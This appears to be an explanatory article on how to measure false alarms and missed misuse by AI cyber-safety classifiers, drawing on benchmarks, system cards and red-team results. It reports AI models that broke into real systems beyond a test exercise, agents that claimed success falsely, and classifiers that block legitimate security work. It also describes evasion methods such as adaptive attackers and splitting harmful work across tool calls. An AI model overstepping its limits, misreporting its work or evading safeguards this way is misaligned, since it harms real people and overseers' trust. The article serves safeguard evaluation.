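*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an informal study from June 2026, found that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly blocked 43 of 120 academic multiple-choice questions, a false positive rate of 36%. The questions came from MMLU, a standard exam-style benchmark, and each ran separately through Claude Code. Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions.

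| Subject | Blocked |
|---|---:|
| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |

The 36% rate depends on taking 15 questions from each of eight subjects. It would have been zero with only the three subjects in the first row, and 71% with only biology, chemistry and medicine. If 1% of coding sessions contained one question from those last three subjects and nothing else caused a flag, about 0.7% of sessions would be falsely flagged. The study also warns that its results are a snapshot, and Anthropic retuned its biology safeguards in August.

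The computer security result doesn't carry over either. The test had only 15 questions, and a classifier that wrongly flags 18% of such questions would still have a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of them. The questions also tested knowledge, whereas a coding agent runs commands. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran Fable 5 through Claude Code on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The fallback model answered at least one request in 27.6% of the 801 trials. That isn't a rate for ordinary coding either, because it covers all of Fable's dual-use classifiers and the benchmark includes tasks such as breaking a cipher. Anthropic's figure at launch was under 5% of sessions. All three results can be right because they come from different mixes of work.

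### What chat tests are still good for

Chat tests can quickly reveal specific faults. If a classifier flags "kill a Python process" but not a reworded version, engineers have found a keyword problem without running an agent. The 120-question probe showed that the classifiers were blocking basic biology. Engineers can also rerun a fixed set of prompts after every update to check whether an old fault has returned.

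If a classifier lets through a plainly worded request for ransomware in a chat test, it has a serious gap. But blocking that request doesn't establish that the classifier catches misuse reliably, because it may still miss the same work divided into twenty tool calls.

Chat tests are also informative about the opening request of a session, which often looks like a chat prompt. *SkillShield* (2026) tested six models on 731 ordinary software tasks, sent as single prompts, with each of five existing defences. None of the defences led to a refusal on safety grounds. This is some evidence that routine coding requests rarely cause refusals at the start of a session, but the test stopped before the agent had opened a file or run a command.

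## Measuring missed misuse with benchmarks and red-team sets

Few users are attackers, and those who are try to hide it, so evaluators usually measure misses on misuse they stage themselves. Some use a benchmark, a fixed set of cases they can rerun on every new version of a classifier. Others use red-teaming, in which people or programs play the attacker and change their approach when an attempt fails. Both methods can reveal gaps and show whether one classifier is better than another. But the evaluator chooses the attacks, so the measured miss rate can differ greatly from the miss rate in ordinary use.

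### Building a test case

Each case needs a task, a sandbox and a scoring rule. The task is what the pretend attacker wants, such as ransomware that locks a folder of documents. The evaluator should match it to a specific rule in the developer's policy, because a classifier that ignores a request the policy doesn't cover has not made a mistake. The evaluator also decides how much the pretend attacker reveals, and when. A session that opens with a plain request for ransomware is much easier for the classifier to catch than one in which only the agent's commands reveal the purpose.

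The sandbox is an isolated computer with dummy victims, where the agent can attack without hurting anyone. Isolation matters most when the evaluator tests a classifier alone, because the test requires recordings of an agent carrying out misuse. An easy way to get them is to run the agent with its safeguards off.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with the cyber safeguards off and internet access deliberately on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests.

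Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models broke into real systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that this search had missed. Evaluators should therefore check that the test environment is cut off from the internet before the first run, and not count on finding the problem in the transcripts afterwards.

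The scoring rule should depend on what happened in the sandbox, since an agent may claim success when it has failed. In one of Anthropic's tests, a program checks whether the attack worked, and a separate grader looks for runs that passed this check by taking a shortcut.

### What the score counts

Suppose an evaluator runs 200 staged misuse sessions through a complete system. The model refuses 90 of them at the start. The classifier flags 80 before the agent has made anything usable and another 6 only afterward. It never flags the remaining 24. The agent fails at the task in 10 of those and completes it in 14.

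| What the evaluator counts | Sessions | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| The model refused | 90 of 200 | 45% |
| The model did not refuse, and the classifier never flagged the session | 24 of 110 | 22% |
| The model did not refuse, and the classifier flagged the session late or never | 30 of 110 | 27% |
| The attacker got something usable | 20 of 200 | 10% |

A developer could publish any of these as the result of its misuse test. The third row fits the earlier definition of a false negative, which counts a late flag as a miss. The last row matters most to a potential victim, but it depends on the agent's skill as well as the safeguards. If a stronger agent had succeeded in the ten sessions where this one failed, completed harm would have risen from 10% to 15% with no change in the classifier.

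Evaluators should count fallbacks separately, because Opus 4.8, the weaker model, might complete a task that Fable 5.1's classifiers flagged. Anthropic accepts this on the grounds that Fable 5.1 then gives an attacker no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 would. Evaluators should record which model produced each harmful output so that readers can distinguish sessions the classifiers missed from sessions they flagged and Opus 4.8 completed.

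### Public benchmarks

The oldest of the well-known sets, Meta's *CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023), tested whether models would help with the steps of a cyberattack. A second model judged whether each answer would be useful to an attacker. The tested models only wrote text, so the score measures how often they complied, whether or not the attack would have worked.

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tests agents with simulated tools on 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories of harm, one of them cybercrime. The researchers scored refusals separately from how much of the task the agent completed. This distinguishes an agent that declines from one that tries and fails, but most of the tasks are unrelated to coding.

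The tasks in *RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) are closer to a coding agent's work. In one part, agents receive risky Python and shell code to run inside containers, and scripts check whether the damage occurred. In another, they receive 160 requests to write harmful software. Many cases in the first part involve code that would be dangerous no matter who asked for it, so stopping them may be the job of a permission classifier rather than a misuse classifier. An evaluator would have to decide which cases the misuse policy covers before counting unflagged ones as misses.

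The original refusal results on all three sets come from 2023 and 2024 models, which developers have since replaced. *CyberDualEval*, the 2026 set discussed earlier, is a better guide to current models, but the purpose of its requests is explicit.

In *When Harmful Intent Dissolves into Technical Detail*, Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026) at Purdue University generated about 2,200 requests that describe a series of legitimate-looking operations without stating their harmful purpose. To recognise the harm, an agent has to work out what the operations would do together. The researchers ran nine agents in OpenHands, an open framework for coding agents, and compared relying on the agent to refuse after reading the prompt with using a guardrail that checked each step the agent took.

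The guardrail caught significantly more of the harmful cases, though it still missed what Xu and colleagues call "a non-trivial fraction". They recovered part of the guardrail's advantage more efficiently by having the agent predict its next actions and their likely consequences before acting. The first comparison matters more for measuring a misuse classifier, because some of the evidence appears only once the agent starts work. A test that stops at the prompt will therefore overstate the miss rate of a classifier that also reads tool calls.

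Results also varied widely between areas of cybersecurity, so a single average depends heavily on how many cases each area contributes. The labels may also be a weakness. The researchers used several language models to confirm that each request was harmful, so a request too well disguised for those models to recognize would have dropped out of the set. A classifier built on a similar model would probably miss that request too, so the set may understate how often such classifiers miss misuse.

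### Developers' tests of refusals and coverage

In May 2025, OpenAI reported malware refusal rates of 0.97 and 0.98 for codex-1, the model Codex launched with. Those scores are now out of date, but developers still publish similar figures.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes a test of malicious use of Claude Code. Anthropic ran 61 malicious prompts ten times each, asking for such things as malware and software for spying on people without their consent. Mythos 5.1 refused in 90.3% of the runs, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 in 90.7%, and Opus 5 in 83.6%. The difference between 90.3% and 90.7% is about two runs out of 610.

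Mythos 5.1 did not refuse in about 59 runs. Anthropic ran the test without its production classifiers, so the result doesn't show how many of those runs a classifier would have stopped. The 59 runs could come from six prompts that nearly always get through, which would be a specific gap for engineers to close, or from dozens that occasionally get through. Reporting a score for each prompt would distinguish between these two cases.

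Refusal scores can also improve because a model refuses more requests of every kind. On the same kind of test, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more benign ones. A miss rate should therefore be reported with the false positive rate for the same version.

According to the September card, Anthropic also measured the recall of Fable 5.1's classifiers on harmful examples from the prohibited and high-risk dual-use categories. The classifiers saturated the test, meaning they reached the top of its scale. A saturated test can still expose a new fault after an update, but it can't rank two classifiers that both reach the top.

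How much a top score proves also depends on where the test examples came from. Anthropic trained the classifiers on a collection of harmful cyber exchanges and on attacks written by its own automated red-teamers, and weighted the data towards long agentic tasks. If the test examples came from the same collection, the score would show that the classifiers had learned their training data, but much less about how well they catch attacks from elsewhere.

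Anthropic also sampled real requests about finding vulnerabilities from the output of its monitoring probes and had a language model grade them. Its policy is to block searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, which it considers more typical of attackers, and to allow them in source code. The safeguards on Sonnet 5 failed to catch all the requests about compiled programs.

Real requests make better test cases than invented ones, but this sample includes only requests that the monitoring probe recognised. Fable's blocking system also begins with a probe, which selects which requests go to the second classifier. If the two probes miss similar requests, the sample will leave out many of the requests that the blocking system misses.

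Capability benchmarks are another source of misuse cases. ExploitGym measures how well agents turn 869 known vulnerabilities into working exploits. The policy for general users requires blocking that work, so every task can also serve as a misuse case, and the scoring program is already written. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers fired consistently on all the cyber capability evaluations it tested. But the purpose of exploit-building tasks is obvious, so they test the classifier only on attackers who don't hide what they're doing.

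These results are for Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its successor on 9 November, and a new release needs new measurements even if the policy stays the same.

### Attackers who try again

Because the attacker in a fixed benchmark follows only one plan, Anthropic also uses an automated attacker. This is a language model without the usual safety training, and it can call the target model up to 400 times to reach one goal. When the safeguards block a call, the attacker finds out and can change its approach. The goals include ransomware, large-scale data theft and exploitation of known flaws, and a program in the sandbox checks whether the attacker reached them.

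Such a test measures how often the attacker reaches its goal, not how often the classifiers miss a harmful request. An attacker may succeed after hundreds of blocked calls, or fail even though the classifiers missed several harmful ones.

For Fable 5.1's release, Anthropic removed two tasks, added seven and upgraded the grader, then ran the revised test on Fable 5.1 and three earlier models. It found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5. Because the tasks changed, scores from the revised test aren't comparable with those Anthropic published before.

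When a test allows repeated attempts, the measured success rate depends heavily on whether it is counted per attempt or per scenario. Anthropic's card has an example from prompt injection, where the attacker's target is the user. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios against Fable 5.1 with injection probes on. Only 2.05% of the attempts succeeded, but the attacker succeeded at least once in 18 of the 40 scenarios (45%). If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, about 39 scenarios would have had at least one. The successes were therefore concentrated in some scenarios, which neither rate shows alone. The rates don't carry over to misuse, but a misuse test with retries can produce the same pattern.

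Results from human testers are even harder to turn into a rate. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests, in tasks that required an exploit for a publicly documented flaw. It got no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but it reported 11 possible breaks, one of which turned out to be permitted patching work. Dividing 11 by 6,500 (0.17%) doesn't give a meaningful rate, because the requests were steps towards a few goals and the testers chose each one based on how the last one went.

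The unit of scoring also matters in the other ten breaks, where Fable 5.1 answered only requests that its policy allows. Six produced no working exploit. In the other four, the testers got one, but a less capable model supplied the critical steps. The classifiers made no mistakes in any of the ten if each request is scored against the policy, but up to four are misses if each session is scored by actual harm, depending on how much Fable 5.1 contributed. Anthropic expects that less capable models could do as well unaided, which testers can check by giving the weaker model the same task on its own.

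Two other groups got less. 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan, a security company, used its own automated attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use queries and got useful answers to two, both dual-use. These results are best read as a lower limit on the resources needed to break Fable 5.1's safeguards on these tasks. A better-funded or luckier group might still succeed.

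### The mix of attacks

A benchmark's miss rate is an average over the kinds of misuse in it:

miss rate = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + …

where m is the miss rate for one kind of misuse and w is that kind's share of the cases. An evaluator can measure each m by staging attacks. The shares in a benchmark are whatever its designers chose, whereas the false negative rate in use depends on the shares among real attackers.

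Suppose misuse sessions come from two kinds of user. Naive users ask for what they want and give up if blocked, and the classifier misses 5% of their sessions. Adaptive users look for a way around the block, and the classifier misses 80% of their sessions. Suppose also that real misuse sessions are split evenly between the two groups, while nine in ten benchmark cases imitate naive users.

| Source of the mix | Naive | Adaptive | Miss rate |
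|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Benchmark | 90% | 10% | 12.5% |
| Real misuse that the classifier caught | 83% | 17% | 18.0% |
| All real misuse | 50% | 50% | 42.5% |

The benchmark is wrong by a factor of more than three, although it measured both kinds of session perfectly.

Weighting the cases by the misuse that the developer has observed can still leave the estimated miss rate far too low, as the middle row shows. The classifier catches 95 of 100 naive sessions but only 20 of 100 adaptive ones, so adaptive attackers look rare in the record of known misuse. Weighting by that record gives 18%, which is closer to the true rate than 12.5% but still less than half of it.

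An evaluator can correct for this by dividing the number of attacks caught of each kind by the share of that kind the classifier catches. Here 95 divided by 0.95 and 20 divided by 0.20 both give 100, which restores the true mix. The correction works only if the miss rates measured on staged attacks also hold for real ones, and a kind of attack that the classifier never catches doesn't appear in the record. Developers therefore need evidence of misuse that doesn't depend on the classifier, such as reports from victims or investigations of whole accounts.

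### A 99% block rate on one technique

The classifier that Anthropic trained after Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. This is Anthropic's best-known figure, but it gives only one m in the equation, a miss rate below 1% for that technique, and doesn't measure the miss rates for others. Even this m may soon matter little, since attackers have no reason to keep using a technique that almost always fails.

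The figure does show that the repair worked. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Its opinion is independent, but it isn't a rate either.

A more informative test would try each known technique on many tasks. Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a whole class. Breadth is one of four factors in Anthropic's draft severity scale, and a technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for it. Two classifiers could each miss ten cases in the same red-team set, one because of ten narrow techniques and the other because of a single technique that worked on all ten tasks. Their miss rates would be equal, even though the second classifier has the more dangerous fault.

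The scale also scores how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious then, but today it rates zero because every scanner can detect the flaw. Many test sets rely on old, public flaws because they are safer to work with and easier to score. A miss on such a case is evidence that the classifier failed to recognise an attack, but the attacker may have gained almost nothing from the attack.

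### Keeping test cases out of training

A classifier can do well on attacks like those it trained on and badly on others, as the injection detector PIGuard did in the tests described earlier. Misuse classifiers could have the same problem, because developers train them on the attacks their red teams find. Training on these attacks is a sensible way to improve a classifier, but developers can then no longer use them to test it.

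The remedy is a held-out set that the people who train the classifier and choose its threshold never see. The evaluator should keep all the variations of a technique on the same side of the split, because red-teamers write many variations on one idea and a random split would put close copies on both sides. Preferably, the test attacks should come from a different team. Another good source is attacks that outsiders report after the developer has frozen the classifier, because it can't have been trained on them. Anthropic invites such reports through a public programme for security researchers.

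Even a held-out set becomes less reliable with use, because each time developers examine the misses and fix them, the set becomes a little more like training data. Publishing the cases speeds this up and gives attackers a list of what got through. Evaluators can publish the design and a few harmless examples, keep the rest private, and replace part of the set with each release. They also need to keep some old cases to tell whether a changed score reflects the classifier or the new cases.

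### Separate rates for naive and adaptive users

Nobody knows what share of misuse comes from adaptive attackers, and that share changes as classifiers improve and easy attempts stop working. Evaluators should therefore report separate rates for the two groups instead of averaging them. In the example above, "5% of naive sessions and 80% of adaptive ones" is more useful than any of the three averages.

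For naive users, the evaluator can run each held-out case once, without feedback, and count the sessions that the classifier doesn't flag in time. For adaptive users, the natural measure is the share of goals they reach within a stated budget, since a 5% success rate within 400 calls is a different result from 5% within ten. The budget should specify the number of calls, the hours of human work, and whether the attacker could use other models or open new accounts.

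How a test handles accounts can raise or lower the adaptive rate. If the attacker can collect hundreds of blocks on one account without consequences, the attack is easier than it would be on a live service that suspends accounts. But a real attacker can also spread the work over many accounts, or take a month to come up with a better idea. An automated attacker limited to one account and one afternoon can't do either, so its failure to get past the classifier doesn't put an upper limit on what the classifier would miss.

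## Measuring false alarms on legitimate coding work

False alarms are easier to measure than misses, because misuse is rare and hidden, while legitimate coding work is common enough that evaluators don't have to stage it. Choosing which legitimate work to test is the hard part, since a classifier that almost never interrupts web developers may interrupt security engineers every day.

Evaluators can measure false alarms in four ways, from cheapest to most expensive: replay recorded sessions through the classifier, test it on hard negatives, compare a model's task scores with and without safeguards, or count interventions among real users. Most figures that developers advertise are intervention counts, which are the hardest to convert into a false positive rate.

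### Replaying recorded sessions

In a replay test, the evaluator takes a finished session known to be benign and passes it to the classifier piece by piece, as the live system would have done. For the date-parser session described at the start, the classifier would receive the user's request, then each of the four tool calls with its output, then the final answer. If the classifier flags any of these pieces, the session counts as a false positive. The test doesn't interrupt anyone's work, and the evaluator can run two versions of a classifier on the same sessions, so any difference in their results can't come from a change in users or tasks.

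The replay has to contain everything the live classifier would receive, including memory and connected tools. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists both among the triggers for a fallback on Opus 5. Fable's classifiers start with a probe of the model's internal activations, so the evaluator has to run the recorded text through Fable again to recreate those activations.

Outsiders have a harder time measuring false alarms. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, new API accounts can no longer edit Claude's earlier context while keeping the record of its thinking. Anthropic introduced the restriction to stop competitors from copying the model, but it probably also prevents outsiders from replaying some sessions exactly.

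The recordings can come from coding benchmarks, the developer's own engineers or users. Benchmark tasks are easy to label because the evaluator knows what each one requires, but they cover a narrow range of work. User sessions cover much more, but someone has to establish that they were benign.

User sessions can also bias the result if a classifier was running when they were recorded. That classifier will have stopped some sessions and handed others to a weaker model. An evaluator who keeps only the sessions that finished normally throws out the ones most likely to cause false alarms. In the extreme case, replaying a classifier on sessions it already let through gives a false positive rate of zero, however bad the classifier is.

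A replay of a recorded session is reliable only up to the first flag. In a live session, a weaker model might have taken over at that point and written different code, so the rest of the recording may not match what would have happened. The evaluator can measure how many sessions contain a flag and how early the first one comes, but not how many flags a user would have encountered.

### Hard negatives

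Most coding sessions contain nothing that looks like an attack, so a classifier that handles security work badly can still have a very low false positive rate on a replay of ordinary work. Hard negatives, which are legitimate tasks that resemble attacks, test the classifier on security work directly.

| Legitimate task | Why it resembles misuse |
|---|---|
| Patching a known vulnerability | The agent may trigger the flaw to check that the patch works |
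| Analysing logs after a break-in | The logs contain the intruder's commands |
| Reverse engineering malware | The agent reads real malware and explains how it works |
| Rebuilding a program from its compiled version | The agent studies a binary, as an attacker without the source code would |

Evaluators should report a separate false alarm rate for each kind of task. They also need to check each task against the policy, because the policy may call for blocking a malware analyst whose work is harmless.

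It helps to pair each hard negative with a similar harmful task. The harmful version of a patching task might use the same repository and the same flaw, but have the user ask for an exploit to run on a stranger's server. A classifier that flags both tasks is probably reacting to the topic, and one that flags neither may be missing attacks.

For Fable 5.1, Anthropic built a set of hard negatives from real traffic. It sampled cyber-related sessions from Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 and had a language model pick out those involving purely defensive work, such as secure coding, patching and containing a break-in. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these tasks than Fable 5's did, but more than the classifiers on Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 did.

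This comparison is the best published evidence that the Fable classifiers became more accurate on defensive work, because Anthropic used real tasks that its policy allows. It probably understates the problem of false alarms, though, because Anthropic kept only purely defensive sessions and left out mixed ones, such as those where an engineer writes a small proof of concept before patching a flaw. The labels also depend on the model judge, and people may bring different work to Fable than they brought to the older Opus models.

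Endor Labs, a software security company, ran Claude Code with Fable 5 on a benchmark in which an agent must fix vulnerabilities in real code without breaking it. According to WireByte's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026), the model attempted all 200 tasks without a safety refusal. This doesn't establish that there were no false alarms on these hard negatives, because Claude Code normally responds to a flag by falling back to Opus 4.8 rather than refusing. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article on outside tests of Fable 5, Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event and not in the answer. An evaluator who reads only the answers could therefore find no refusals even if Opus 4.8 had written many of the patches.

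The measured intervention rate depends heavily on whether it is counted per run or per turn. In ProgramBench, an agent gets a compiled program and its documentation and has to write new code that behaves the same way. Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 on these tasks with the classifiers on, using single agents and teams. The fallback model completed at least one turn in 72% of the runs, but under 1% of all turns. Anthropic did not label these interventions, but the tasks don't ask for vulnerabilities or exploits, so most were probably false positives.

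The closest result for OpenAI comes from *CyberDualEval*, in which GPT-6 Astra and its filters refused 1.2% of analysis requests. This rate is low for hard negatives, but it covers only one kind of defensive work.

### Task scores with and without safeguards

A false alarm matters less if the fallback model completes the task as well. To measure the loss, an evaluator can run the same tasks on the same model with and without its safeguards. Anthropic did this with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights, on the 66 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, mostly in science and engineering. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% over 660 trials. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% over 990 trials, with Opus 4.8 completing the task when the cyber classifiers intervened.

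The 5.1-point gap is uncertain because each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points. If the errors are independent, the gap is only about twice its standard error, and the true difference could be from roughly zero to ten points. Comparing the two models task by task would probably give a more precise estimate.

Even an exact gap would not give the false positive rate. It depends on three quantities:

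gap = f × (s − w)

Here f is the share of trials with an intervention, s is the unrestricted model's success rate on those trials, and w is the success rate when the fallback model takes over. With a gap of 5.1 points, the classifiers intervened in 5.1% of trials if Mythos would have solved all the interrupted trials and Opus 4.8 solved none. If s was 60% and w was 40%, they intervened in about 25%. If Opus 4.8 did just as well as Mythos, there would be no gap, however often the classifiers intervened. A 5.1-point gap therefore means that the intervention rate was at least 5.1%, but it doesn't set an upper limit.

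The gap can also grow when the classifier hasn't changed. On the same benchmark, Mythos 5 scored about 45% and Fable 5 about 42%, a gap of three points. The stronger the original model, the more the score drops when a weaker model takes over, so a larger gap for Fable 5.1 doesn't mean its classifiers made more mistakes.

The gap also does not show that the interventions were wrong. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blog post about the release, paddo (2026) argues that the benchmark contains no cyber tasks, so the points were lost to false alarms. That conclusion is based on Anthropic's list of the main subjects, which include physics simulation, formal proofs and GPU performance. It may well be right, but checking it would require reading the interrupted trials. Paddo also quotes a footnote in which Anthropic attributes the gap to its "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards". The classifiers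 that users received may therefore lower the score by less than the published comparison suggests.

Scores also depend on what happens after a flag. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Anthropic gave Fable zero for any task in which the safeguards intervened. This sets w to zero and makes the same classifier appear to reduce performance more. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, an independent tester, published Fable 5's results with and without refusals counted as failures. Counting them as failures lowered its overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but lowered its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%. Those questions aren't coding, but they show how easily an average can hide a severe problem in one area.

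Tasks that trigger a fallback may be harder to begin with than those that do not, so comparing their pass rates does not isolate the effect of the fallback. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% for those that Opus 4.8 took over. Running Fable and Mythos on the same tasks avoids this problem, but few outsiders have access to Mythos, and hundreds of long agent runs are expensive.

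### Counting interventions in deployment

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This is the best-known figure on false alarms, but it counts every fallback, whether right or wrong, so it isn't a false positive rate. It also includes the classifiers for biology, chemistry and distillation (copying a model by training another on its answers) as well as cyber.

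The figure does set an upper limit on wrongful interruptions. Out of 10,000 sessions, fewer than 500 had a fallback, so the classifiers wrongly interrupted fewer than 500. If 300 of the sessions with a fallback contained requests that the policy requires blocking, the classifiers wrongly interrupted fewer than 200, or about 2%. If almost none did, the false positive rate could be close to 5%. Finding the actual rate requires reading the flagged sessions.

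The ceiling also applies only to the average across users. Suppose 4% of sessions are security work, and the classifiers interrupt three-quarters of those and 1% of the rest. The overall rate would be just under 4%, which fits Anthropic's figure, but the product would be nearly useless to security workers. Anthropic's average also mixes coding with every other use of Fable, so the rate in Claude Code could have been higher or lower.

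Outside testers and Anthropic's own later tests found much higher rates on harder or more technical work.

| Model and work | Unit | Share with an intervention |
|---|---|---:|
| Fable 5, users at launch | Session | Under 5% |
| Fable 5, Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index | Task | About 8% |
| Fable 5, Terminal-Bench, tested by Davidovich and colleagues | Trial | 27.6% |
| Fable 5, Agents' Last Exam | Task | About 35% |
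| Fable 5.1, coding tasks in a prompt-injection test | Run | About half |
| Fable 5.1, ProgramBench | Run | 72% |

None of the figures in the table is a false positive rate for ordinary coding. Most of the fallbacks that Artificial Analysis recorded were on science questions. The prompt-injection figure, which paddo quotes from Anthropic's system card, comes from tests in which the user is the victim. A misuse flag in those tests is arguably a false positive, but few programmers face that much hostile text. The table mainly shows how much the intervention rate can vary with the type of work.

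### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

Anthropic has since published several changes in the intervention rate, but they don't form a continuous series. The first was an increase in false alarms in routine coding, from the classifier that Anthropic announced on 30 June after Amazon's bypass. Anthropic didn't say how large the increase was.

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Anthropic said Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from its cyber safeguards than from the previous safeguards on Fable 5. If the baseline includes the June classifier, some of this improvement only reversed the increase in interventions which that classifier caused. For example, if the classifier had doubled the intervention rate, a 60% cut would leave the rate at 80% of its launch level.

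Anthropic gave two reasons for the reduction: the classifiers had become more precise, and Fable 5.1 now allowed users to look for vulnerabilities in source code. The second is a policy change that would reduce interventions even if the classifiers were no more accurate. The invented figures below show two ways 100 interventions could fall to 40.

| Reason for the intervention | Before, case A | Before, case B | After, both cases |
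|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Looking for vulnerabilities in source code | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| Benign coding | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| Exploits and other work still blocked | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 40 |

In case A, false alarms on benign coding fell by two-thirds. In case B they fell by only a third, and most of the improvement came from the new policy. Anthropic's test on defensive sessions suggests that accuracy did improve, because the old policy already allowed that work. But Anthropic hasn't published how much of the 60% came from better accuracy and how much from the new policy. It could measure this by replaying the same sessions through both classifiers and scoring both against the old policy, then against the new one.

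Anthropic also describes the change as 60% fewer false positives. That would mean 60% fewer interventions only if correct blocks fell by the same proportion or were too few to matter. Calling the newly permitted searches false positives also measures the old classifier against a policy it wasn't trained to enforce.

The biology update of 7 August is easier to interpret. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to exempt more benign uses, retrained it and checked that it still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. If the new classifier misses few of the harmful or dual-use requests that the old one caught, most of the earlier fallbacks must have been on harmless requests. This would follow from Anthropic's decision to launch Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked.

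Interventions per session may also fall without changing the number of interrupted users. Suppose 30 sessions have one intervention each and another 10 have seven each, for a total of 100. If the new software stops the repeated flags, those 10 sessions have one intervention each and the total falls by 60%, to 40. The classifier still interrupts the same 40 sessions.

Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). The testing covered Anthropic's chat app, Claude Code and Cowork, its agent for office work. Cyber blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If those two categories account for nearly all the blocks, cyber made up roughly three-quarters of them on Fable 5.1, though this estimate has a wide margin of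 error because the percentages are rounded.

The two 60% reductions cannot safely be combined to conclude that Fable 5.2 has 84% fewer cyber interventions than Fable 5, because one is an expected change per Claude Code session and the other comes from early tests across three products. Neither can be applied to the 5% launch figure, which covers all the classifiers.

Fewer blocks could also mean that the classifier misses more misuse. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. If so, the change helped users without helping attackers. Readers can't check this from the number of blocks, because a developer can always reduce that number by raising the threshold for blocking.

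Fable's intervention rate can also fall because users change their behaviour, even if the classifier hasn't improved. A security engineer who keeps getting blocked may stop using Fable for security work, and Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 directs such users to Opus 5 with verified access. Developers can avoid this problem by running the old and new classifiers silently on the same live sessions and recording what each would have flagged.

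OpenAI's figures for the safety reasoner's precision and for exploit tasks completed under Daybreak Blue don't measure how often Codex interrupts an ordinary programmer. Anthropic's 0.4% false positive rate for Claude Code's auto mode doesn't measure this either, because auto mode uses a permission classifier rather than a misuse classifier.

### Complaints and issue trackers

Security practitioners complained about Fable 5 as soon as it came out. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, wrote that it "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, said that asking it to "write secure code" triggered its safeguards. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* (2026) reported both complaints.

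Complaints continued after Anthropic loosened the safeguards. When Fable 5.1 came out, the founder of an AI routing company told Axios that interventions were one reason the company's users wanted to rely less on Claude. Paddo found a commenter on Hacker News, a technology forum, who claimed to have verified access and still found Fable unusable for writing rules to detect attacks.

At launch, Anthropic called the safeguards "stricter than would be ideal" and promised to reduce false positives. Dianne Na Penn, a product head at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company was already working on improvements. Anthropic argues that strict safeguards let it release the model sooner to everyone else. Whether that was a good trade depends partly on how many people the safeguards interrupted, which can't be determined from complaints.

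Complaints alone can't give a false alarm rate because they don't show the total number of sessions. Fifty reports on Claude Code's issue tracker could come from a thousand sessions or ten million. Some people report the same fault several times and many never report it. A user who gets a good answer from the fallback model may not care that the model switched. Press coverage can also increase the number of reports when the classifier hasn't changed.

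Headlines can make an anecdote look like a statistic. When Claude Fable 5 launched, Anthropic reported that something triggered the safeguards in under 5% of sessions. It didn't say how often they blocked greetings. But the Executive Brief combined that figure with a complaint about harmless prompts in its headline, *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*.

Complaints are much more useful for identifying which kinds of error to test for. Suiche's example suggests that the classifier may react to the word "secure". An evaluator could check this by running the request in 100 fresh sessions, varying the repository and the wording. If the classifier flags the original wording nearly every time and the reworded versions almost never, engineers have found a specific fault. They would still need a sample of real sessions to estimate how many users it affects.

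## Sampling real sessions under privacy limits

Real sessions show how often each kind of case comes up, but they are hard to sample. Misuse is so rare that a small sample may contain none, and developers have promised many customers that the developers' staff will not read their sessions. A measurer needs a sampling design that finds enough misuse and a privacy arrangement that doesn't exclude the users who matter.

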